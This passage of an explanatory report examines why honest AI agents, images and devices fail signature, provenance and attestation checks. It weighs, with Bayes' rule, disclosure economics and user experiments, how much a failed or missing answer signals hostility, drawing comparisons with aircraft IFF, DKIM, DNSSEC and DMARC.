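A wrong clock can make a signed web request fail. Simon Willison, a software developer, published the signature from a request that ChatGPT's agent made in August 2025. It was set to expire exactly an hour after it was created. Any signature with that lifetime will appear to have expired on arrival if the website's clock is more than an hour fast or the agent's clock is more than an hour slow.

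The signature in Willison's example also covers the path of the requested page. Many websites route visitors through intermediary servers, some of which rewrite the path. If a server rewrites it before the website checks the signature, the signature no longer matches the request, even though nobody has tampered with the request. Nottingham's *Web Bot Auth*, a presentation to the IETF, lists coping with common web infrastructure among the constraints on any signing scheme.

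Other failures begin with a mistake by the agent's operator. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, the documentation for a website-testing tool, describes operators who publish an example key from the signing standard as their own. The standard also prints the private half of each example key, so anyone could sign with it. Websites that follow the draft rightly reject these keys, even though the operator has only made a copying mistake.

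An operator may also forget to renew a certificate, or a designer may brighten an image in software that doesn't update the image's content credentials. Nobody seems to have published how often each of these mistakes makes a harmless system fail a check.

### Credentials that disappear on upload

Content credentials often disappear when someone posts a file online. In a small test, The Washington Post generated one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried valid credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with default settings. None of them kept the credentials or let users see them, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any indication of where the video came from.

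Even the company that attached the credentials may not preserve them. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that an OpenAI image uploaded to ChatGPT lost its credentials in the chat copy, while the original file still passed on OpenAI's verification page. This is one user's report, but anyone can repeat the test.

A larger audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, examined whether platforms tell users that an image or video is AI-generated. In early 2026, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

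| Platform | Share of AI-generated posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

These percentages do not measure how often platforms strip credentials. A platform can read a credential and not show a label, or recognise an AI-generated image by other means after its credentials are gone. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the credentials project, told Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent" and that many platforms do read the data.

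A newspaper editor can't tell from missing credentials whether a picture on social media came from a camera that never attached any or from an AI tool whose credentials were lost along the way.

### Faults in the verifier

Some of the missing labels were the platform's fault. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, a technical standards body for the news media, reports that in the same audit Pinterest recognised the credentials on OpenAI's images but not those on Google's, even though both companies use the C2PA format. Google's images carried the correct credentials, but Pinterest failed to read them.

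A verifier may also reject a sound device because its list of approved makers is too short. Keylime accepts a TPM only if a listed manufacturer has signed for the chip. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes a software TPM that runs inside a protected virtual machine. No listed manufacturer had made it, so the researchers had to rewrite the part of Keylime that checks where a chip comes from, though the rest of the process worked unchanged.

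Lists of keys can go out of date too. Google tells websites to keep a temporary copy of its agents' public keys so they don't have to fetch them for every visit. If an operator changes its keys and a website keeps using an old copy, the website will reject genuine signatures.

A verifier outage affects far more systems at once. If Intel's verification service cannot reach NVIDIA's, no server that depends on both can get a complete result, even a healthy one. When hundreds of servers that passed yesterday all fail in the same minute, the verifier's operators should suspect their own service first. There are few public figures on how often verifiers cause failures, just as there are few for broken signatures.

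Verifiers can help honest users recover from a failed check. Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* describes a dialog that Android apps can show after a failure. The dialog can guide the user through fixing a network connection or updating an old copy of Google's software, and then the app can repeat the check.

### Operators who prefer not to identify themselves

An operator may have a good reason to hide its identity from the website running the check. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives the example of a bot that checks whether a housing or employment site discriminates against some of its visitors. A site that can recognise the bot can block it. Shopping sites could also block price-comparison tools, and government sites could block people who track law enforcement.

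EFF, an American digital-rights group, points out that journalists and archivists also depend on automated access. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, it warns that websites could use cryptographic identification to shut out anyone who has not paid.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why operators might worry. The researchers sent seven agents to a test site after turning on the free AI bot controls offered by Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites from unwanted traffic. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare blocked it because it had identified itself.

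Other websites reward bots that identify themselves. Shopify, for example, allows more requests from bots that sign, according to CHEQ. Whether an operator gains by signing therefore depends on how each website treats bots that do.

Some critics object to the company doing the checking. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a scheme in which operators fill in a form asking Cloudflare to recognise their agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures in principle but objects to making Cloudflare the judge of which agents count. A developer who agrees might refuse to apply, even though their agent is harmless and able to sign.

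Companies could also plausibly refuse to attest because the evidence would reveal trade secrets, such as when they replace a private model. But documented cases are hard to find, and no one seems to have counted refusals, whatever the reason.

Rescorla and Barnes propose a way for a bot to answer without giving its name. An organisation would vet the bot's operator and issue an anonymous credential. The website would learn that the bot belongs to a vetted group, but not which member it is. This is close to a mode 4 reply, which marks an aircraft as friendly without naming it. A website can limit how many requests each bot makes, but it cannot blocklist one troublesome bot. The design is an early draft, and its security has had little analysis.

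### The phone that is not on Google's list

A sound system can fail a check because it isn't on the approved list. For example, GrapheneOS is a version of Android that volunteers and a small team of developers have strengthened against attack. Banking apps often won't run on it because the phone fails Google's Play Integrity check.

An app that uses Play Integrity receives up to three verdicts from Google about the phone. The lowest, "basic", means the check ran on a physical Android device. The middle one, "device", requires a Google-certified phone running its maker's system. The highest, "strong", also requires security updates from the past year. According to *GrapheneOS Play Integrity Usage Notifications Coming Soon*, a forum post from the project, most apps that use the service require the middle verdict. A GrapheneOS phone cannot get it because its owner has replaced the maker's system.

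*Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives Google's reasons. Google cannot give any assurance about the security, privacy or app compatibility of a phone it has not certified. It also cannot rule out that the phone is acting as a proxy, for example by passing on requests from a copy of Android running on a server. This matters to a bank because a fraudster could run many such copies.

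The developers of GrapheneOS reply that the check measures the wrong thing. They say a phone with its original system can get the middle verdict even if it is ten years behind on security patches, while an up-to-date phone with GrapheneOS fails. The update rule for the strong verdict partly answers this objection, but it does not help when an app requires only the middle one.

GrapheneOS phones can prove what they are running in another way. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains that an app can use Android's hardware attestation feature to check the phone's hardware and identify its operating system by the key that signed it. If a bank adds the GrapheneOS keys to the ones it accepts, the phone passes with no change to its software.

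Google can reasonably say that it hasn't certified the phone's operating system, but that doesn't mean the phone is insecure. Under the developers' alternative, though, each bank would have to decide for itself which operating systems to accept, and many banks would rather leave that work to Google.

A group of European companies has offered another list, called Unified Attestation. GrapheneOS has urged app developers to boycott it, according to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026). GrapheneOS's developers argue that companies that sell phones should not decide which operating systems may run apps. PiunikaWeb reports that many people who use alternative versions of Android have lost access to banking apps, but gives no number.

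AI systems can fail in the same way. A small company might run a well-maintained model on hardware that signs correct evidence, but the system could still fail the check because the relying party accepts only software from a few large suppliers.

### How these causes compare with IFF

Most of the harmless causes have a close counterpart among aircraft.

| Cause | Aircraft | AI system | Measured for AI? |
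|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fitted the equipment | A glider without a transponder | An agent whose maker uses no signing scheme | 29 of 30 agents had no documented signing at the end of 2025 |
| The two sides are out of step | A fighter with yesterday's mode 4 key | A server patched before the verifier updates its list | No rate for AI servers |
| The answer is lost on the way | A reply blocked by the aircraft's own structure | A video that loses its credentials on upload | All eight platforms in a test of one video |
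| The challenger is faulty | The jets that USS Gettysburg's IFF failed to identify | Google images whose credentials Pinterest could not read | No rate |
| The operator stays silent on purpose | A crew hiding from enemy receivers | A bot checking a housing site for discrimination | No rate |
| The challenger accepts only its own members | An airliner challenged in mode 4 | A sound server outside the list of approved suppliers | No rate |

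Honest AI systems differ from friendly aircraft in who equips them. An air force buys its own transponders, loads the keys, trains the crews and can ground an aircraft that fails a test. It can't prevent every failure, but it can find out roughly how many of its aircraft should be able to answer a challenge. Nobody has that control over honest AI systems, which belong to large companies, hobbyists, universities and competitors in many countries. Most of these owners have no duty to adopt any particular attestation scheme.

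A company that attests only its own servers is in much the same position as an air force. It can buy suitable hardware, schedule updates and add new hashes to the list before installing a patch. A public website has visitors from everywhere, so it is more like a radar operator watching open countryside, where private pilots may fly without a transponder.

An air force can also tell its crews about a failure, for example through the radio checks that followed the Black Hawk shootdown. But the owner of a small AI agent may see only a refused request, and not learn whether the signature, the clock or the website's list caused it.

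## How strongly does a failed check point to a hostile system?

A failed check is evidence of hostility whenever hostile systems fail more often than honest ones, though it can be very weak evidence. An unsigned request to a website is almost no evidence of hostility if nearly every honest agent also sends unsigned requests, but it is a good reason for suspicion if honest agents hardly ever do.

A missing answer is more informative when honest sources usually give one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a content credential as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". Treating missing credentials as uninformative is good advice for a newspaper editor today, because screenshots and most upload routes strip credentials from honest images. It would be bad advice if every camera and image program attached credentials and every platform kept them.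 An image without any would then be rare, and the editor would have to ask who had removed them. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), missing credentials leave an image's origin unresolved. An editor can accept that and still think one origin more likely than another.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system that failed a check is hostile, based on three numbers: the share of all systems that are hostile (h), the share of hostile systems that fail (a), and the share of honest systems that fail (b).

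Chance that a failed system is hostile = (h × a) ÷ (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

The probability that a system is hostile, given that it failed the check, is the number of hostile systems that fail divided by the total number that fail. Suppose 10,000 agents visit a website and 2 percent of them, or 200, are hostile. If 90 percent of the hostile agents and 30 percent of the 9,800 honest agents fail the check, there are 180 hostile failures and 2,940 honest ones. The probability that an agent that fails is hostile is then 180 in 3,120, or 5.8 percent. If only 1 percent of honest agents fail, there are 98 honest failures, and the probability is 180 in 278, or 65 percent.

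The likelihood ratio, a ÷ b, measures the strength of the evidence. It is 3 when 30 percent of honest agents fail and 90 when 1 percent do. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that an agent is hostile start at 1 to 49, so a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 49, which is again a probability of 5.8 percent.

| Honest agents that fail | Honest failures | Hostile failures | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a failed agent is hostile |
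|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,820 | 180 | 1 | 2% |
| 30% | 2,940 | 180 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 9 | 15.5% |
| 1% | 98 | 180 | 90 | 65% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 180 | 900 | 95% |

The agent failed the check in every case in the table, but its label should depend on how likely it is to be hostile. At 5.8 percent, about 94 of every 100 failed agents are honest, so "unverified" is a fair description. At 65 percent, a relying party could reasonably call a failed agent "distrusted", although about one in three of those labels would be wrong. What the relying party should do next also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which this calculation leaves out.

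For web agents in general, the ratio is probably close to 1. If 29 out of 30 honest agents were unsigned, the same proportion as in the AI Agent Index, the ratio could not exceed 30 ÷ 29, or about 1.03, even if every hostile agent were unsigned. A missing signature would then raise the chance of hostility from 2 to 2.1 percent.

A high ratio doesn't make hostility likely if hostile systems are rare enough. If one agent in a thousand is hostile and 1 percent of honest agents fail, the chance that an agent that fails is hostile drops from 65 percent to about 8 percent. In the wartime example, the ratio was 5 regardless of how many aircraft were enemies, so the chance that a silent aircraft was an enemy also depended on how common enemies were.

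### Where the failure rates come from

A relying party can estimate the honest failure rate by running the check on systems it knows are honest, much as Lincoln Laboratory did with parked aircraft. The hostile failure rate is harder to estimate, because the relying party only knows about the hostile systems it has caught. Its records can also be misleading. If a website blocks every unsigned agent and logs each block as a stopped attack, every attacker in the log will be unsigned, whatever the blocked agents were trying to do.

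The estimate of how often honest systems fail the check should come from systems like the one in question. If an unsigned request carries the name of ChatGPT Agent, which normally signs everything, the most obvious explanation is that another program has copied the name. A missing signature on a request that carries the name of a Google agent is much weaker evidence of copying, because Google's agents don't always sign.

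An agent's history also matters. If an agent has signed thousands of requests and then stops, its owner may have lost the key or installed a faulty update, but the change still deserves more attention than silence from an agent that has never signed. The same is true of a transponder that stops replying in mid-flight.

While a verification service is down, honest and hostile systems all fail the check, so the ratio of their failure rates is 1 and a failure is no evidence of hostility. A relying party that applies its usual ratio during an outage will suspect most of its honest visitors.

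### Adding a second check

A second check can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons. Suppose 30 percent of honest agents and 90 percent of hostile ones fail each of two checks. If the checks are independent within each group, meaning that failing one doesn't make an agent more likely to fail the other, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3 × 3 = 9. The chance that an agent is hostile then rises from 5.8 percent after one failure to 15.5 percent after two. If only 1 percent of honest agents failed each check, two failures would raise the chance to 99.4 percent.

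The second check can also clear an agent. Under the same assumptions, 70 percent of honest agents and 10 percent of hostile ones pass it. An agent that fails the first check but passes the second has a 0.9 percent probability of being hostile, less than the initial 2 percent.

In practice, honest agents often fail both checks for the same reason. A hobbyist who hasn't given an agent a signing key probably hasn't published its network addresses either. Suppose that 80 percent of the honest agents that fail the signature check also fail the address check, as do 95 percent of the hostile ones. The second failure has a ratio of only about 1.2, and it raises the chance of hostility from 5.8 percent to 6.8 percent. A relying party that treated the two failures as independent and multiplied their ratios, 3 by 3, would greatly overestimate that chance, at 15.5 percent.

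Repeating the same check usually adds little evidence, because whatever caused the first failure often causes the next. Ten unanswered challenges to a Tornado whose IFF has lost power provide about as much evidence as one. Repetition helps when the cause comes and goes, as with a fade zone or a brief network fault.

A website would learn more by watching what an unsigned agent does. An agent that starts trying stolen passwords is very likely to be hostile, and its maker's decision not to adopt a signing scheme doesn't explain that behaviour.

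### When everyone can answer

An owner can often choose whether a system answers. Economists have studied a similar choice, in which a seller can prove a product's quality or say nothing. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) worked out what a buyer should conclude from silence. According to the summary in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), only the worst sellers stay silent if disclosure is free and the buyer knows that the seller has the information. Economists call this process "unravelling".

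Imagine ten hosting companies with security scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each can prove its score at no cost, and customers assume a silent company has the average score of all the silent ones.

1. If all ten stay silent, the average is 5.5, so the companies scoring 6 to 10 do better by proving their scores.
2. The average of the remaining five is 3, so the companies scoring 4 and 5 disclose too.
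3. The average falls to 2, and the company scoring 3 discloses.
4. The average falls to 1.5, and the company scoring 2 discloses.

Only the company scoring 1 is left, and customers can work out its score from its silence. Under these conditions, it is correct to assume the worst about anyone who doesn't answer.

A partial answer would not help a company much. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that sellers in these models may make vague statements as long as they are true. If a company proved that it scores "at least 4", a fully sceptical customer would assume it scores exactly 4. An anonymous credential is similarly vague, because it shows only that a bot belongs to a vetted group. A website that reasoned like the sceptical customer would treat every holder as the least trustworthy member of the group.

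Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something. If proving a score costs each hosting company the equivalent of two points, the companies scoring 1 to 5 stay silent. Customers rate each silent company at 3, the group's average, so the company scoring 5 would gain two points by proving its score, which only covers the cost. Customers therefore underrate that company, but assuming it scores 1 would be even less accurate.

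*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives an exact condition for full unravelling in a model where disclosure costs vary by chance. If the worst possible value counts as zero, full unravelling can occur only if no party's disclosure cost ever exceeds its own value. Even then, there may be a second stable outcome in which some parties stay silent. The meaning of silence can therefore depend partly on what everyone already expects it to mean.

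Attestation may likewise require an owner to buy new hardware, pay engineers or reveal a trade secret. Labelling content can also damage a reputation. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An honest illustrator who uses AI therefore has a reason to leave the label off.

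The age of the evidence can have a similar effect. *Information Divergence* models parties with information about something that tends to drift back towards its average, where the information differs only in age. The older the information already is, the less its value changes as it ages further. Any certification cost, however small, then prevents full disclosure, and the parties with stale information stay silent. The owner of a server that last measured its software months ago might also stay silent, and that silence would suggest old evidence more than a hostile owner.

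### When some have nothing to show

The inference also weakens if some sellers have no evidence to disclose, because a buyer who hears nothing can't tell whether the seller is hiding bad news or has no news. Dye (1985) introduced this idea, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed it.

Suppose ten more hosting companies enter the market, again with scores from 1 to 10, but with old hardware that can't produce evidence. Customers don't know which companies have the old hardware. Companies that can prove a score of 5 or more will do so. The four that can prove only a score of 4 or less will stay silent, as will the ten with old hardware. The average score of these 14 silent companies is about 4.6, not far below the average of 5.5 for the whole market.

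Now suppose only one company, with a middling score of 5.5, lacks the hardware. The companies scoring 1 and 2 still stay silent to pass as lacking it too, but the average score of the three silent companies drops to 2.8. Silence is now stronger evidence of a low score because fewer sound companies have an excuse for it.

Most web agents have no way to sign, so they are closer to the market with ten excuses, while a company that sells confidential computing is closer to Grossman and Milgrom's case. The company already has the hardware, its customers know that, and they are paying partly for attestation. If it refuses to attest a server and gives no reason, a customer has much more reason to be suspicious than a website has with an ordinary unsigned agent.

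Even there, "the worst" need not mean "hostile", since the company may be hiding an unpatched driver. The models also hold only if the seller can prove the quality the buyer cares about, and attestation can't prove good behaviour.

### How hostile systems may respond

If websites punish agents for silence, attackers have a reason to get valid credentials. An attacker can do this without much difficulty by publishing a signing key or renting a server that passes attestation. There seem to be no published figures on how many hostile agents already have valid credentials.

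Suppose that in the original example attackers obtain so many credentials that only 10 percent of hostile agents fail the check, while 30 percent of honest agents still do. The likelihood ratio is now one-third. An agent that fails has a 0.7 percent probability of being hostile, compared with 2.6 percent for one that passes. Failing the check is therefore mild evidence of honesty, and a website that still blocks unsigned agents mostly blocks honest ones run by hobbyists.

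But honest owners may also respond to the pressure to sign. Suppose it cuts their failure rate from 30 percent to 1 percent, while the hostile rate falls from 90 percent to 30 percent. The ratio for a failed check rises from 3 to 30, and the chance that a failed agent is hostile rises from 5.8 percent to 38 percent. But the check now misses 140 of the 200 hostile agents instead of 20, so the chance that an agent that passes is hostile also rises, from 0.3 percent to 1.4 percent.

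How far attackers adapt depends on how much money and effort a credential takes to obtain. *Unspectacular Feed* describes the distinction between conventional and handicap signals in signalling theory, the study of how people judge claims that others might fake. A conventional signal, such as a label someone applies to their own image, is reliable only if others punish false ones. A handicap signal takes so much money or effort to produce that deception is not worthwhile. A self-published key is close to a conventional signal. A credential that requires weeks of vetting and a deposit would be closer to a handicap signal, but it would also keep out more honest hobbyists.

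A verifier can also show how secure a credential is. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that people may put too much trust in provenance signed at a low security level. The C2PA is defining security levels for the certificates that sign content credentials, but in February 2026 it had no guidance yet on how those levels should affect what viewers see. If a newspaper's software shows the same tick however well the signing key is protected, a forger will choose a weakly protected key.

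### How people read a missing answer

Nobody seems to have tested how engineers interpret attestation failures. In experiments, members of the public draw conclusions from silence but often misjudge how much it means.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory of unravelling in a simple game. One player chose whether to reveal private information, and the other then had to act. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, so silence should have made the other player suspicious, but many were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. How much players withheld depended on how they expected others to react, and on average their expectations were correct.

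The VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Feedback could provide some of that help. But website operators who refuse every unsigned agent never find out which ones were harmless, so they have little chance to correct their estimates.

When a screen draws attention to missing information, people can become too suspicious. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. About half of the participants saw some posts with records marked "incomplete" or "invalid". According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an incomplete record lacked information, perhaps because someone had used editing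 software that didn't support the provenance standard. An invalid record was one that somebody had tampered with.

Participants trusted an honest news article about half a point less on the rating scale when its record was marked incomplete than without that mark. They trusted another honest article more than a full point less when its record was marked invalid. In both cases, their judgments of whether the article's claim was accurate were also further from the truth. They could not know how often honest articles have incomplete records, so they could not have worked out a likelihood ratio.

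Some participants did not understand the words on the screen. One was unsure whether "invalid" meant the item had failed a check or the check itself had gone wrong. Another suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something more condemning, such as "unreliable source", which would judge the publisher even though the finding was only about the record.

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, measured how much a valid provenance record adds to trust by showing news previews to 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States. On a seven-point scale, trust in the news source was 0.13 points higher with a credentials logo than with no label, and 0.50 points higher with full details of the image's origin and editing. The gains were slightly larger for outlets that people initially trusted less.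 A logo alone made no difference for American outlets. The experiment does not show whether readers would distrust an unlabelled image once most others had labels.

In other experiments, the missing item was a warning, so people could take its absence as good news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "disputed" warning on six of the 12 false headlines. The warnings lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but headlines without a warning gained about 0.01. The researchers asked some of this group what a missing warning meant, and 21.5 percent said fact-checkers had verified the headline.

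A second experiment, with 1,568 participants, used a much more obvious stamp and asked which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, participants would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false ones. When 12 of the 16 false headlines were stamped "FALSE", they would consider sharing 16.1 percent of those, but 36.2 percent of the unstamped false headlines.

The participants' reasoning was partly sound. Half of all the headlines were true, but after 12 false ones had been stamped, 16 of the remaining 20 were true, so an unstamped headline was more likely to be true. Participants went wrong only on the four unstamped false headlines. For a third group, the researchers also stamped 12 of the true headlines "TRUE", which left four true and four false without a stamp. A missing stamp was then no evidence either way, and participants were no longer more willing to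 share unstamped headlines, but slightly less. Pennycook and colleagues had predicted from Bayes' rule that the extra willingness would disappear.

Recent experiments have found similar but generally small effects for AI labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labelling three of those six images lowered belief in the labelled ones by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the unlabelled images by about 0.02. The increase was clear for authentic photographs but smaller for unlabelled AI images, where it could have been due to chance.

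*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change, because two reactions cancelled out. Seeing labels on some images made people think unlabelled images were more authentic, but also made them more sceptical of images in general.

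People also confuse an image's origin with the truth of the claim beside it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labeling AI images slightly raised the share of false claims beside them that participants correctly rejected, from 82.1 to 84.9 percent. But people who had seen labels were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims beside AI images. The lack of a label correctly indicated that a human had made the image, but it was no evidence that the claim was true. A relying party would make the same mistake if it assumed that an agent with a valid signature is well behaved.

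Some readers distrust an image even when nothing is missing. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Readers who believed an image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated its quality lower by a similar amount, even if the photograph was authentic.

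## Should an invalid answer count for more than no answer?

An invalid answer usually deserves no more suspicion than silence. Both become much stronger evidence of a problem once someone with authority over a name announces that a valid answer should exist. The standards for email, domain names and internet routing include versions of this rule.

One reason for the first half of the rule is that emails often change in transit. Passports don't change by themselves on a journey, so a border guard would worry more about a traveller with a forged passport than about one who had left a passport at home.

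### Email signatures that break on the way

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets a domain's owner take responsibility for an email. The sender signs each message and the receiver checks the signature with the domain's public key, as in Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme for AI agents.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) tells receivers to treat a message with only bad signatures the same as one with no signature. Crocker had taken this position while engineers were drafting the first version, writing in *dkim-base-01 nits and semi-nits* (2006) that a message with a failed signature should be handled "as if that signature is not present".

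The standard also advises against refusing mail solely because a signature is missing or fails, because doing so "would cause severe interoperability problems". It allows an exception when two parties have agreed in advance to exchange only signed mail. Receivers can still reasonably give unauthenticated mail no trust and no good reputation, which is close to what "unverified" means for an AI system.

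One reason for this leniency is that servers change messages in transit. A mailing list may add an unsubscribe line, which breaks the author's signature. Word to the Wise's *You can't DKIM sign a cabbage* describes a less obvious cause. Many honest emails break minor formatting rules, for example by having a line longer than 998 characters. A security filter may correct the formatting after the message has passed a DKIM check, and a second check then fails. The same email may pass at one mailbox provider and fail at another.

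The other reason is that an attacker can leave the signature off. Suppose a server receives 1,000 honest messages, 50 of them with broken signatures, and 1,000 spam messages, 200 of them with broken signatures. If the server rejects every message with a broken signature, it stops 200 spam messages and loses 50 honest ones. Once the spammers notice, they stop attaching signatures. The rule then stops no spam, but the server still loses the 50 honest messages.

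A mailing list that breaks the author's signature can add its own, and one good signature is enough. Crocker and colleagues also distinguish a failed signature from one that the receiver can't check yet, perhaps because the server with the public key is down. In the second case, the receiver may hold the message and try again later.

### Why some receivers reject broken signatures anyway

Some mail administrators refuse messages with broken signatures despite this advice. They argue that signing is optional, but anyone who signs should do it properly. In their view, a domain that publishes a key has in effect promised valid signatures, and the owners of faulty mailing lists should repair them rather than expect others to accept broken signatures. One administrator at an organisation that handles a lot of mail reported that the only DKIM problems there came from a couple of badly run mailing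 lists and many spammers.

Critics reply that a published key shows only that the domain signs some of its mail. They also question whether the rejection achieves anything, since a spammer loses nothing by dropping the signature. Both sides could be right, because a broken signature may be good evidence of spam at that organisation today but would stop being so if enough receivers acted on it.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes a successor to DKIM in which servers that alter a message record their changes, so the receiver can undo them and check the original signature. If most servers adopted this, fewer honest messages would fail without explanation, so an unexplained failure would count for more.

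### Unsigned and bogus domain names

The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.de into a network address. Computers usually look names up through a server called a resolver. DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory so that a resolver can detect forged answers.

A resolver that checks DNSSEC calls an unsigned domain "insecure" and uses the answer anyway. If a domain should be signed and the check fails, the resolver calls the answer "bogus" and returns an error.

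A resolver can tell which domains should be signed by checking the level above. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley explain in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that the parent domain publishes a record containing a hash of the child's key. The root of the directory publishes this record for .de, and .de publishes one for example.de. Resolvers have the root's key built in. If a domain has no such record, the parent provides signed proof that the record doesn't exist.

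A record in .de shows the resolver that example.de's answers should be signed, so it rejects an answer with a missing signature just as it rejects one with a wrong signature. An attacker therefore gains nothing by stripping the signatures.

By contrast, a resolver ignores signatures that the parent hasn't announced. CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that a scan in October 2026 found 1,230 .pk domains that were signed but had no record in the parent. Resolvers treat these domains as unsigned, so signing doesn't protect their owners, but a mistake in a signature won't make their websites unreachable either.

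### Routes that contradict a published statement

The networks that make up the internet announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. Sometimes a network announces a block that belongs to someone else, by mistake or to intercept the traffic. RFC 6811, an IETF standard, describes how a router can check for this.

The holder of an address block publishes a signed statement naming the network allowed to announce the block. If an announcement matches a statement, the route is "valid". If no statement covers the block, the route is "not found", and operators normally accept it. If a statement covers the block but doesn't match the announcement, the route is "invalid", and operators who enforce the check drop it.

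In this check, a route is invalid when its announcement contradicts a statement the address holder published earlier. No signature has failed, because the announcement doesn't carry one. The holder may have caused the mismatch, for example by moving to a new provider and forgetting to update the statement.

### Letting the domain owner ask for rejection

DMARC, a later addition to email, lets a domain's owner publish how it expects receivers to handle messages that use its name in the "From" line but fail authentication. The owner can ask receivers to reject these messages, quarantine them (usually in a spam folder), or do nothing special. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version.

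A message passes DMARC if it has a valid DKIM signature from the domain in the "From" line or a closely related one. It can also pass through SPF, which checks whether the sending server is on a domain's list of allowed servers. If it doesn't pass through SPF, a message with no signature fails just as one with a broken signature does. Under DKIM alone, both would merely be unauthenticated.

Receivers do not have to follow the owner's request, because some authorised messages still fail authentication, mainly when they pass through forwarding services or mailing lists. Under the new standard, as quoted by the email company EmailLabs, receivers "MUST NOT reject incoming messages solely" because the owner has asked for rejection. Unless they know something more about the message, they must quarantine it.

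DMARC also helps domain owners find their own mistakes. An owner can start by asking receivers to give failed messages no special treatment and to send reports about them. The reports may reveal a forgotten newsletter service that doesn't sign its mail, which the owner can fix before asking receivers to reject messages that fail.

### When a failure becomes evidence

These standards differ mainly in who announces that a valid answer should exist.

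| Standard | Who makes the announcement | If there is none | If there is one and the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM alone | Nobody | The receiver treats a bad signature like a missing one | Does not arise |
| DNSSEC | The parent domain | "Insecure": the resolver uses the answer | "Bogus": the resolver refuses it |
| Route validation | The holder of the address block | "Not found": operators normally accept the route | "Invalid": operators who enforce the check drop it |
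| DMARC | The owner of the "From" domain | The receiver decides | The receiver quarantines the message if the owner asked for rejection and nothing else is known |

The announcement is useful because a forger can't easily remove it. The forger controls the message, including any signature on it, but not the record that the real owner has published elsewhere. An announcement inside the message would be worthless, because the forger could delete it along with the signature.

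Asking receivers to reject mail that fails authentication does not by itself make honest failures rare, though. Suppose a bank and a university both do this, and each has 1,000 messages arrive with its name in the "From" line. In each case, 20 of the messages are forgeries, and all 20 fail. The bank writes directly to its customers, and only 0.1 percent of its genuine messages fail. That is about one message, so a failed message has a 95 percent chance of being forged. University staff post to mailing lists, and 5 percent of their genuine messages fail. That is 49 messages, so a failed message has only a 29 percent chance of being forged.

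People who have to give the right answer must also know what it is. The Black Hawk pilots over Iraq did not know the right mode 1 code and routinely sent the wrong one, so the published code was a poor guide to what friendly helicopters would send.

An announcement also protects only the name it covers. Herr and Levine point out that DMARC doesn't protect against names that look similar. A forger can register a domain one letter away from the bank's, sign every message correctly and pass the check.

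### The price of an honest mistake

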